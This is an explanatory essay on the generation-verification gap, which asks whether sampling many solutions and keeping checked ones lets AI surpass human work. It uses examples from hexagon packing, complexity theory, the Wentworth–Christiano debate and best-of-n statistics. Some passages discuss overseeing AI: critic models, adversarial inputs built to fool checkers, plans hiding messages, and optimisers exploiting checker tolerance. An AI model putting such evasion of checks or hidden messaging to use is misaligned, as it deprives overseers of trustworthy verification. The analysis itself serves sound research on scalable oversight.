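# The generation-verification gap: whether checking solutions lets AI trained on human work surpass the best humans

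## The argument and the terms it uses

The generation-verification gap is the margin by which checking a solution is easier than producing it. Filling in a hard Sudoku grid can take an hour, but checking that every row, column and box contains all nine digits takes a minute. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives a more extreme case, on which much of internet security depends. A computer can multiply two 1000-digit prime numbers instantly, but finding the two primes from their product is practically impossible.

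Language models learn largely by imitating what people have written, which suggests that they might approach the best human work but never surpass it. The generation-verification gap matters for AI because, according to a short argument, a model can surpass that work by making many attempts and keeping only those that pass a reliable check.

### Learning from human text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the first stage of training, developers run it over a very large amount of human writing and compare its prediction at each position with the token the author wrote. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to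 lower the average penalty. This makes the model better at predicting what a person would write next, whether or not that text is true or clever.

Training produces a probability distribution over texts, the human-like prior. To get an answer, software draws the next token at random according to the model's forecast, adds it to the text, runs the model again and repeats until the answer ends. This is called sampling, and a hundred samples from the same question can give a hundred different answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that grade their own answers, points out that selection cannot improve the answers if software always takes the most likely token, because it then produces the same answer every time.

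The generator is whatever produces candidate solutions, usually a model but sometimes a person. The verifier, or checker, is whatever judges them. It can be a suite of software tests, a proof checker (a program that confirms each step of a formal proof), a human expert, or another model. The human frontier is the best result any person or group has achieved on a task so far. It is much better than a typical expert's result, and it changes over time.

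### Why imitation seems to have a ceiling

A model trained perfectly to imitate human writing would write as people do. Asked for a proof, it would produce the kind people post online, with mistakes at about the rate people make them. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, conclude that imitation on its own "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" on many important tasks, because new theorems and technologies lie outside what people have already written down. They imagine training a model on expert answers from earlier periods. A model trained on answers from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem through spirits in things, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to move from one way of thinking to the next.

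That is a good illustration, but it leaves open whether a billion samples from the Newtonian model would have included a page of relativity, and whether anyone could have told that page from the nonsense around it.

Other writers deny that the ceiling follows from the training. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model would have to factor each number to predict the list correctly. So training keeps rewarding improvement well past the human level. Commenters on the post replied that an incentive to get that good doesn't mean a model will, and that no one had shown that a model of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, could.

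Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a different argument in March 2023 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023). He said a good enough predictor could extrapolate from ordinary people to how someone with far greater insight would behave, even if no such person exists. That insight would come from the data of regular people, he said, because predicting them well means understanding what produces their behaviour. He added that this would work to a decent degree but not indefinitely.

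Both replies depend on the model's ordinary output being better than human work. The generation-verification argument assumes much less, because it concerns the rare samples that are better than the model's typical ones. It allows that a typical sample is no better than typical human work.

### The four premises

1. The human-like prior gives some probability to solutions better than any that people have yet produced.
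2. A verifier can recognise such a solution when one turns up.
3. The probability is large enough for one to turn up within a number of samples that somebody can afford.

Therefore a system that generates many candidates and keeps the one the verifier prefers can pass the human frontier. Systems that run in a loop need a further premise:

4. Training the generator on the selected outputs raises the probability of such solutions in the next round.

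Premise 1 assumes very little. A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, any text has some chance of appearing, as it would from a machine typing random letters. The human-like prior matters for premise 3 because it makes good solutions far less rare than random typing would. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and one expert in four would make the right move at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is about one in a million. A computer might make a million attempts, but no mathematician will, so the combination may never have occurred even though every step is ordinary.

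The same multiplication also works against long answers. A comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes an objection by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that each token a model samples takes it slightly further from the human text it learned from, and later tokens build on earlier mistakes. In the comment's example, ChatGPT analyses a chess game, writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, and carries on as if it had. If each step has a 99% chance of being sound, an answer of 1,000 steps is sound throughout about once in 23,000 attempts, and a fast checker can find that one among the failures. At 5,000 steps the odds are worse than one in 10^21, and a checker helps only if it can catch errors along the way. LeCun's objection therefore concerns premise 3, and how much it weakens that premise depends on the error rate and the length of the task.

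### Eleven hexagons

One geometry problem is to fit eleven regular hexagons with sides of length 1, without overlap, into the smallest possible regular hexagon. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) reports that the best human packing had an outer side of 3.9434. Three numbers describe each small hexagon, two for its position and one for its rotation, so a packing is a list of 33 numbers.

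Premise 1 holds if a better packing exists, since anyone can write 33 numbers as text. Premise 2 is also easy to satisfy. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) describes a check that compares every pair of hexagons for overlap, which for eleven means 55 comparisons, and confirms that each hexagon lies inside the boundary. If the packing passes, the program compares its outer side with 3.9434. The verifier only has to recognise a better packing, not prove that a packing is the best possible, which nobody can do yet. By area alone, the outer side must be at least √11, about 3.317, and *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that for six or more pieces its software generally could not prove a stronger bound.

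Premise 3 is the difficult one. A blind guess at 33 numbers, each correct to three decimal places, succeeds about once in 10^99 attempts. Relabelling the hexagons and rotating or reflecting the picture gives nearly half a billion equivalent answers, but this barely improves the odds. A language model would do better than blind guessing, but probably not nearly well enough.

So the record-breaking systems instead sample programs that look for packings. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and rewrites such programs, reached a side of 3.931. Kravatskiy and colleagues had a model write three routines, one to propose a starting arrangement, one to improve an arrangement and one to shake it up. Their system ran the routines from ten starting points, kept the best result, then repeatedly shook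 and improved it, accepting a new arrangement only if it was at least as good. The best packing determined the program's score, and the system sent high-scoring programs back to the model for rewriting. After about ten hours on one machine, they had a packing with a side of 3.9245, half a percent below the human record.

The case is weaker evidence for language models than it first appears. Berthold and colleagues wrote the problem as equations and inequalities, gave it to general-purpose optimisation software without a language model, and got 3.92451, the same figure to four decimal places. They also mention an attempt to replicate AlphaEvolve with open-source tools, in which the language model ended up writing a program around a standard optimisation routine. Generating and checking clearly beat the old human record, but it is doubtful that the human-like prior was needed here. The argument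 is more interesting for tasks where no one can write down the equations.

### Where the argument breaks

Premise 2 fails when the checker is poor. Berthold and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem when packing hexagons, even though hexagon packing is about as easy to check as problems get. Optimisation software normally lets a solution break a constraint by about one part in a million, and it tends to use up that allowance to get a better score. Some of their improvements were about that size. They tightened the tolerance a hundredfold, built a safety margin into the constraints, adjusted the finished packings, and then required every constraint to hold with zero tolerance in the computer's standard arithmetic. They note that this is still not a proof in exact arithmetic.

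A checker can also err by rejecting good solutions. Silver and Sutton describe an expert who scores a system's proposals, such as health advice, before anyone tries them. The system can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues, and they call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling". The limit then comes from the verifier rather than the generator. They propose scoring by measured consequences instead, such as a change in resting heart rate or an exam result.

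If the solution is too rare, premise 3 fails, and even a perfect checker doesn't help. Cook's primes are an example. One multiplication is enough to check a proposed pair of factors, but nobody could draw enough samples to find the right pair when the primes have 1000 digits. A wide gap between checking and finding therefore doesn't guarantee that guessing will work, and sometimes the gap is wide because guessing fails.

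Premise 2 does not apply where no checker exists. Sampling can still produce a hundred different answers to the question of which constitution would serve a country best two centuries from now, but there is no way to identify the one that beats all human proposals. Taking the most common answer would only return to the centre of the prior, where the human ceiling lies.

### Three routes, and who has argued for them

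People use the gap in three ways:

- **Selecting among samples:** the generator produces many complete candidates and the system submits the one the verifier prefers.
- **Search:** the verifier scores partial solutions, so that the generator spends its attempts on the promising ones and errors don't pile up unseen.
- **Training on checked outputs:** developers retrain the generator on the candidates that passed, which is where premise 4 comes in.

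The general idea is much older than language models. Computer scientists have long asked whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, a question they call P versus NP. The recent form of the argument appeared in several places within about a year. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's o1 model, used Sudoku as an example in a 2024 interview with the venture firm Sequoia Capital. He said a correct grid is easy to recognise, so with enough time one could try possibilities until one fits. Cook wrote in November 2024 that an unreliable AI answer is acceptable wherever checking it is far easier than producing it.

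Song and colleagues formalized the idea most precisely in December 2024. They write J(f) for the average score of a generator f, and define the gap between f and a verifier g as the average score after g has filtered or reweighted the outputs, minus J(f). This measured gap is a gain in accuracy, whereas the generation-verification gap refers to a saving in effort. They name three conditions for a model to improve itself: its outputs must vary in quality, the verifier's scores must carry information, and retraining must closely reproduce the filtered results. In one round, the new model is guaranteed to gain at least the measured gap minus the loss in retraining. For example, if a generator is right 30% of the time, its accepted answers are right 50% of the time, and retraining loses at most 5 points, the next model is right at least 45% of the time.

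That calculation does not include the best human's performance, however, so a model could show a positive measured gap on school mathematics and still be far below a good mathematician.

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton argued for the loop, citing *AlphaProof*, a theorem-proving system that started from around a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Later that year, Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* described AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check, using the eleven hexagons as an example. Wei's law states that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. If "possible" means possible in principle, factoring the product of two 1000-digit primes is a counterexample for now. If it means feasible with resources someone has, the law already assumes premise 3.

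## Which tasks are easier to check than to solve

People who argue that checking is easier than solving often cite the conjecture that P does not equal NP, which most computer scientists expect to be true. But the conjecture covers far fewer tasks than their claim does, and it doesn't establish whether an essay, a refrigerator or someone else's software is easier to check than to make.

### What P ≠ NP would show

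Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and slow if that number grows faster than any such power, as 2ⁿ does. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can answer. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast method can check. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a fast program V such that the answer for an input x is "yes" exactly when V accepts x together with some string c no longer than a fixed power of n.

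For sudoku, x is the printed puzzle, the question is whether it has a solution, and the certificate c is a completed grid. The verifier V compares the grid with the clues and checks the 27 rows, columns and boxes, which takes 243 cell reads at nine cells each. For factoring, the question is whether a number has a factor between 2 and some limit, c is the factor, and V does one division.

Every problem in P is also in NP, because V can ignore c and solve the problem itself. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that at least one problem in NP cannot be solved quickly. Nobody has proved it, and a proof would show less than people often assume.

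The P ≠ NP conjecture concerns the worst case. Sudoku on larger and larger grids is one of the hardest problems in NP, so if P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some of those grids. But a newspaper puzzle can still be easy. One with 30 clues has 51 empty cells and about 5 × 10^48 ways to fill them with digits, yet an ordinary computer solves it in a fraction of a second because each clue rules out most of the possibilities. Most theorists doubt that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast way to factor could exist even if P ≠ NP. Internet security therefore depends on a separate assumption, that typical products of two large primes are hard to factor.

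The P ≠ NP conjecture also covers only problems that already have a fast checker. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made this objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He wrote that people get the intuition that checking is easier from problems in NP, but those problems are in NP because checking them is easy. One commenter replied that the conjecture is still significant, since it is far from obvious that any problem should be quick to check but impossible to solve quickly. That is fair, but it doesn't help determine whether writing a good essay is such a problem.

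### Sorting tasks by hand

Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to solve, such as sudoku and crosswords. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. The questions in BrowseComp may each take a search through hundreds of websites to answer, but a direct search shows whether a proposed answer fits.

Other tasks take about as much work to check as to solve. A person adding two 900-digit numbers works through 900 columns, and checking the sum means working through them again. Wei gives another example, some data-processing programs, where following someone else's code takes as long as writing it.

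Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Wei cites Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and the test cases that a programming site such as Leetcode runs against every submission. Suppose a reviewer needs an hour to read a program, and writing a thorough set of tests takes ten hours. The tests start to save time after about ten programs, and after a thousand, the time spent writing them comes to 36 seconds per program. This matters a great deal for a system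 that makes thousands of attempts. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. In Wei's example, a list of famous Dutch soccer players helps to check an answer to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but the checker still has to look up any player who isn't on the list.

Kim adds in *Rethinking Verifiability* that an answer key can do more than save effort, because without it the people in charge may not know how to check the solution at all. But an answer key exists because somebody has already solved the problem, so it can't show that a model has gone past the best human result on that problem. It can help only indirectly, when it is used to train a model that later does better on problems without a key. Tests, however, can often be written before anyone has a solution. For example, the overlap test for the eleven hexagons works equally well on packings that nobody has found yet.

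### Verifier's law

Wei names five conditions that make a task easy to train AI on:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The score follows the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
5. The score is continuous, so that it ranks many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

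The diet clearly fails the second condition, and probably the fourth as well, since people cheat on diets and differ in many other habits. A mathematical proof fails the fifth, because it is either right or wrong. Wei suggests averaging over many problems, so that a model that gets 40% of its proofs right scores higher than one that gets 30%. This works for training on a large collection of problems. On a single unsolved problem, however, every attempt scores zero until one succeeds, and the average doesn't show which failures came close. In the hexagon problem, by contrast, a packing with a slightly smaller outer side gets a slightly better score.

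Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to build a reinforcement learning environment, where a model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts to score higher. Under that definition, the claim about ease of training is nearly a tautology, because it comes close to saying that training on scores works better when the scores are good.

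The testable claim is that meeting all five conditions is enough for AI to solve a problem. Factoring is a counterexample to the unqualified law, but it doesn't refute Wei's more careful prediction that any solvable problem meeting all five conditions will be solved within the next few years. Factoring meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, because checking a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was. The prediction could turn out to be false, although "solvable" is as vague here as "possible" is in the law.

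Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. He also points out that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. AI might have done just as well on those, or much worse, and the record of popular benchmarks would look the same. A better test would take tasks that people find equally difficult, rate how easy each is to check before training any AI on them, and see whether the ratings predict progress.

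Such a test needs an account of checkability that doesn't depend on how the training turned out. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. He later accepted in a comment that ease of checking may be what matters in the end, but he wanted people to say what makes one thing easier to check than another. Wei's five conditions are a partial answer, and the law is more useful as a checklist of those conditions than as a law.

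### A program that halts

Wentworth's own counterexample involves programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program can just print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H's answer is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". H's answer about D would then always be wrong, so H cannot exist.

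Several commenters thought this comparison was unfair. A blank program halts, and so does any program without loops or recursive calls. The impossible task is to build one checker that works for all programs, which is a much larger job than producing one program. Another commenter noticed that "generate" had changed meaning. In sudoku, it means finding a solution to a given problem, while in Wentworth's example it means finding a problem that has a given answer.

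One commenter suggested a cleaner example, in which checking is harder than solving. A semiprime is a number with exactly two prime factors, so anyone can make one by multiplying two primes. If the primes have 1000 digits and the recipient gets only their product, there is no known practical way for the recipient to confirm that it is a semiprime, because that would mean factoring it. Cook's example uses the same arithmetic, but there the recipient could check the answer instantly. If the sender includes the two primes, the recipient can confirm the answer with one multiplication and two quick primality tests.

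This supports the most technical reply to Wentworth. According to one commenter, to "verify" here means to check a solution together with its proof, which outside mathematics can be reasoning or citations. Wentworth's generator never supplied a proof that its program halts. The checker can reject a proof that is too hard to follow, so checking stays easy. Another commenter used software as the example, saying that no method can decide in general whether a program computes a given function, but it is easy to check a formal proof that it does.

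The reply is correct, but it moves some of the difficulty to the generator, which has to find both the solution and a proof that the checker can verify. The argument about surpassing people then depends more on how rare good samples are. A model might produce a better algorithm once in a thousand attempts, but one with a complete proof only once in ten million.

### Sending unclear work back

Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, replied to Wentworth in the comments. He thinks most people's intuitions about this come from everyday life. It is easier to review a paper than to write one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and a person can tell that software is useful without being able to write it.

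Christiano compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, and anyone can see that it qualifies. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if someone submitted a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts if it finds one, Christiano would tell them to try again.

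Under this policy the checker also rejects correct solutions that it can't follow. Often this does no harm, because another solution will do. It could matter more when the aim is to surpass the best humans, since a solution better than any people have found may also be hard for people to understand. The policy then works only if the generator can find a clear version of the solution.

Wentworth answered that the halting example was about more than borderline cases. The checker must handle any input, including inputs that somebody may have chosen to fool it. An adversary will submit a program that looks clear but isn't, because an unclear one invites rejection. He also thinks people select for tasks that are easy to check, because those are the easiest to hand to others. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If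 missing one carried a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

Christiano replied that if including an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He accepted that checking whether arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw while a defender has to examine everything. But checking can itself be divided into finding a flaw, which is very hard, and confirming it once someone has pointed it out, which is usually easy. He challenged Wentworth to produce software with a flaw that people struggle to confirm even after someone shows it to them.

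Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, makes the same argument for using AI as a critic in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People will struggle to evaluate an entire code base written by a model, but if a second model points out possible bugs, checking whether each one is real is much easier than finding it.

The argument is strong for true claims, but a checker also has to deal with false ones. In *AI verification bottleneck*, the security consultancy SRLabs describes how automated systems produce plausible security reports with little effort, while the people who maintain the software have to spend time checking them. If one report in fifty is real and each takes half an hour to check, maintainers spend 25 hours for every real flaw. They can shift that work back to the people submitting reports by asking for a working attack with each one, which the maintainers then only have to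 run.

Another commenter in Wentworth's thread raised a different difficulty. If people fix each problem an AI points out until it finds no more, they still don't know whether any remain. Repairs can also interfere with each other. For example, it is trivial to design a medical test that never misses a sick patient, or one that never alarms a healthy patient, but much harder to design one that does both.

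### Flaws that nobody notices

Wentworth answered Christiano's challenge by arguing that if the kind of flaws he has in mind were common, people would mostly not notice them, and would find it hard to recognise even a good example when shown one. He concluded that people's inability to name one is very weak evidence that they are rare. As indirect evidence he offered jury trials, which he called notoriously unreliable. He took this to mean that one lawyer can correctly point out a flaw in another's case without an ordinary juror being able to verify it. A commenter replied that juries could also go wrong because the court explains the criteria badly or because jurors ignore them.

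How weak the evidence is depends on how likely people are to notice such flaws. If they had a 5% chance of noticing each one, they would miss all twenty more than a third of the time, so noticing none would be weak evidence that none existed. If they had a 50% chance, they would miss all twenty only about one time in a million.

To find out, Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to recognise, then ten hours, then a hundred, and seeing how quickly the examples run out. Researchers could also ask people to make such flaws on purpose, or work in areas where claims can be tested directly. In software, for example, someone who claims a vulnerability can prove it by breaking into the system. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise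 the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them.

Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrow question, because some flaws should be harder to find than others, and people should be able to see the moderately hard ones. But his evidence is thin, since it consists of some human-written entries from one contest. The record in mathematics is mixed. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. Kempe conceded once he saw it. The flaw was hard to find and easy to confirm, as Christiano would expect, but checkers had missed it for eleven years. According to Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, there is little evidence beyond anecdote on how often published proofs are wrong.

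### Flaws that buyers miss

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He claimed that if he deeply researched any of the things around him, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or chair, he would usually find that it was bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and chair at the wrong height make his neck sore hours later, and it takes some effort to trace the pain to them. Buyers don't know what to pay attention to, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such things.

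He also used the refrigerator to argue that most real problems lie outside NP. Nobody can write a program that accepts a refrigerator exactly when it is the best one for a particular buyer's long-term values. A formal proof wouldn't help, because the buyer couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were right. One commenter objected that this mixes two meanings of "problem", since a problem in complexity theory is a precisely stated question and choosing a refrigerator isn't one. If the buyer could write down a fast formula that scores refrigerators, a computer could score every model in the shop and pick the highest. The task is hard because it is hard to state what the buyer wants, not because it takes too much computing time.

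Other commenters defended the everyday view that checking is easier than producing. A person can tell that a chair is comfortable without being able to make one. One commenter wrote that hidden flaws in a refrigerator matter to the argument only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. That is a good point against the claim that checking is no easier than producing, but it doesn't address Wentworth's worry. He replied that almost anything has some useful properties that are easy to check, but these usually don't include all the important ones. A buyer or training process that selects for the easily checked properties has no protection against flaws in the others.

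### Working once and never failing

Most of these disagreements are about what the checker has to establish. A person can confirm that a key opens a door by turning it once, but confirming that no other key in the city opens it requires trying them all or understanding the lock well enough to prove it.

In complexity theory, a claim that something works is often in NP because one example proves it, while a claim that nothing is wrong is often in co-NP, the class of problems in which a "no" has a short proof. One failing input shows that a program has a bug, and checking that input takes a moment, but trying every input to a program that reads a single 64-bit number would take about 585 years at a billion inputs a second. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of checking that a plan contains no hidden message, which is hard to confirm by reading the plan even if it is harmless.

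Security is the standard example of a property that is hard to check. *SoK* (2024), a paper on guarantees in software security, compares "this system is secure" to "all swans are white", a universal claim that observation can refute but never confirm. Its later version, *Guarantees in Security* (2024), concludes that people must generally assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. Wei's layperson can check that an Instagram-like site uploads a photo, but can't check that private messages are safe from strangers.

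Formal proof can turn a claim about every possible case into a single object that is easy to check. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) explains that one proof assistant, a program for writing and checking such proofs, can handle statements about machine code, Java programs and network protocols. But a proof covers only the statement as written, under the assumptions made. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes a program that doesn't match its specification from a specification that doesn't match what people needed, and a proof rules out only the first problem.

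*Who Watches the Watchers* reports a test of lean-zip, a compression library with a proof, written in the proof assistant Lean, that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte returns the original. Over a weekend, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude ran a stripped-down version of the library more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the software that the proved code needs to run. It also found a way to crash or stall the library through a file parser that nobody had proved correct.

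A program that meets its specification exactly can still leak secrets because of the hardware it runs on. *When is a Verified Program Secure?* (2026), from UW PLSE, a programming languages group at the University of Washington, discusses how this can happen when processors guess which instructions come next and run them early.

Some solutions that must work on every possible input can be verified with a limited number of tests, because one theorem covers every solution of that kind. A sorting network, for example, is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares two positions and swaps their contents if they are out of order. A correct network for 16 numbers must sort every possible sequence of 16 numbers. A classical theorem shows that it does so if it sorts all 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones. A computer can therefore verify a proposed network in well under a second, even if no person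 understands why it works. There is usually no such theorem for a general program, so passing 65,536 tests doesn't prove that it is correct on other inputs.

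## Repeated sampling and selecting the best

The simplest way to use a verifier is to draw many complete solutions from a generator and submit one that passes. If the verifier accepts every correct candidate and rejects every wrong one, the system succeeds whenever at least one sample is correct. The remaining requirement is premise 3, that a good enough solution is likely enough to appear within a practical number of samples.

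### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the probability that a single sample is correct. If the samples are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Coverage, the probability that at least one of n samples is correct, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, so p = 0.001. Someone who asks it once will almost certainly conclude that it can't solve the problem. But its coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, is about 10% with 100 samples, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. For any small p, the chance that all n samples fail, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−np), so it takes about 1/p samples to reach 63% coverage and 3/p to reach 95%.

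The formula assumes independent samples, which is reasonable when the model starts every attempt afresh from the same prompt. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) examined published logs of repeated attempts and found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem.

If a model fails n times in a row, its chance p of solving the problem on each try is probably below 3/n, since a larger p would have produced a success at least 95% of the time. But no number of failures shows that p is zero. When nobody has solved a problem, there are no earlier successes from which to estimate p, so there is no way to know in advance whether the next thousand samples are worth paying for.

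### The best of n when quality varies

Coverage suits tasks with right and wrong answers. In the hexagon problem, one valid packing can be slightly better than another, so it is more useful to know how good the best of n samples will be. Suppose the quality of a model's samples, measured in standard deviations above the model's average, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Samples | Expected quality of the best | Expected number of times a sample beats all earlier ones |
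|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 |

The last column counts the first sample as a success and holds for any distribution without ties. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) point out in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* that the k-th sample beats all earlier ones with probability 1/k, because each of the first k is equally likely to be the best. The thousandth sample has a 0.1% chance of beating the previous 999, and the 999,000 samples after it bring about seven more improvements on average.

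Those improvements are also small, because a normal distribution thins out quickly far from its average. About one sample in 32,000 is more than four standard deviations above average, and about one in 3.5 million is more than five, so reaching five takes about 110 times as many samples as reaching four. For large n, the expected best of n samples is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average, which increases without limit, but extremely slowly.

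Whether selecting the best of many samples can surpass the best human depends on how good the model's average attempt is. Suppose 10,000 people each try a task once and their scores follow a bell curve. The best score would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average. If the model's scores follow the same curve, the best of a million samples would beat that by about one standard deviation. If the model's average is one standard deviation lower, the best of a million would only match the best human.

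The bell curve assumption is least reliable in the far tail, which is the part this argument depends on. A few hundred samples provide almost no evidence about the shape of a distribution five standard deviations from the mean. Quality can also have a hard limit. In the hexagon packing problem, the outer hexagon's side can't be shorter than √11, however many packings a computer tries.

### How few bits selection adds

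Best-of-n means drawing n candidates from a model and submitting the one the verifier ranks highest. In effect, it is a new generator with a different probability distribution over outputs, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much that distribution differs from the original model's. To compute it, the probability that best-of-n submits an output is divided by the probability that the original model produces it, and the logarithm of this ratio is averaged over best-of-n's outputs. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

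Best-of-n can return an output only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in one sample. Selection therefore makes any output at most n times as likely as before, so the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the model's original distribution is at most log n.

A slightly longer argument gives a tighter limit. Each output has a rank u, the share of the model's samples that it beats. The rank of a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so the density of its rank at u is n·u^(n−1). The new limit is the average natural logarithm of that density over the ranks of best-of-n outputs, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) for a thousand samples and 18.5 bits for a million.

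Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers have often quoted as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. The bound is close when the model rarely produces the same output twice. But if a model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or one bit, however large n is, because best-of-n can do no more than submit the better output every time. They also showed that best-of-n's output beats a fresh sample from the original model with probability at most n/(n + 1), because the fresh sample is one of n + 1 samples that are all equally likely to be the best.

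This limits how much a verifier can help. If all the correct solutions to a problem together have a probability of one in a million, a million samples raise the chance of submitting one to 63%. If they have a probability of one in a trillion, a million samples raise it only to about one in a million. Selecting from a million samples adds at most about 20 bits, so the model itself must give correct solutions a total probability of roughly one in a million or more for selection to be likely to succeed. Selection can still let a model usually solve a problem that it would almost never solve in one attempt.

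### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage on five sets of tasks: mathematics problems stated in words from GSM8K and the harder MATH, mathematics problems stated in Lean, programming contest problems from CodeContests, and reported issues in real software projects from SWE-bench Lite. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in the first four sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made only 250 attempts at each software issue, because each attempt is a long session of reading and editing code.

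That model solved 15.9% of the software issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts, it solved 56% at least once, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. With enough attempts, both Llama models and the DeepSeek model passed the single-attempt score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had beaten them on every task when each model made one attempt.

Sampling a weaker model could also be cheaper. With the same supporting software, five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one GPT-4o attempt per issue solved 24% for $39. Each DeepSeek attempt cost about 0.7 cents, so a million attempts at a single issue would cost about $7,200, which is a lot for an ordinary bug but very little for an important unsolved problem.

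Small models gained the most in relative terms. Google's Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. But eight models in the Pythia family solved none of the problems, even with 10,000 samples each. Brown and colleagues guess that Pythia's training data contained too little code. A perfect verifier did not help these models because none of their samples was a correct program.

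The smallest models' results in mathematics may partly reflect lucky guesses. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The researchers marked an attempt correct if its final answer matched the answer key, and 10,000 attempts give a model many chances to guess a small whole number. They also read 105 correct solutions by a Llama model and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them. But that model was much stronger and was solving easier problems, from GSM8K, so the check doesn't show whether Pythia's reasoning was sound.

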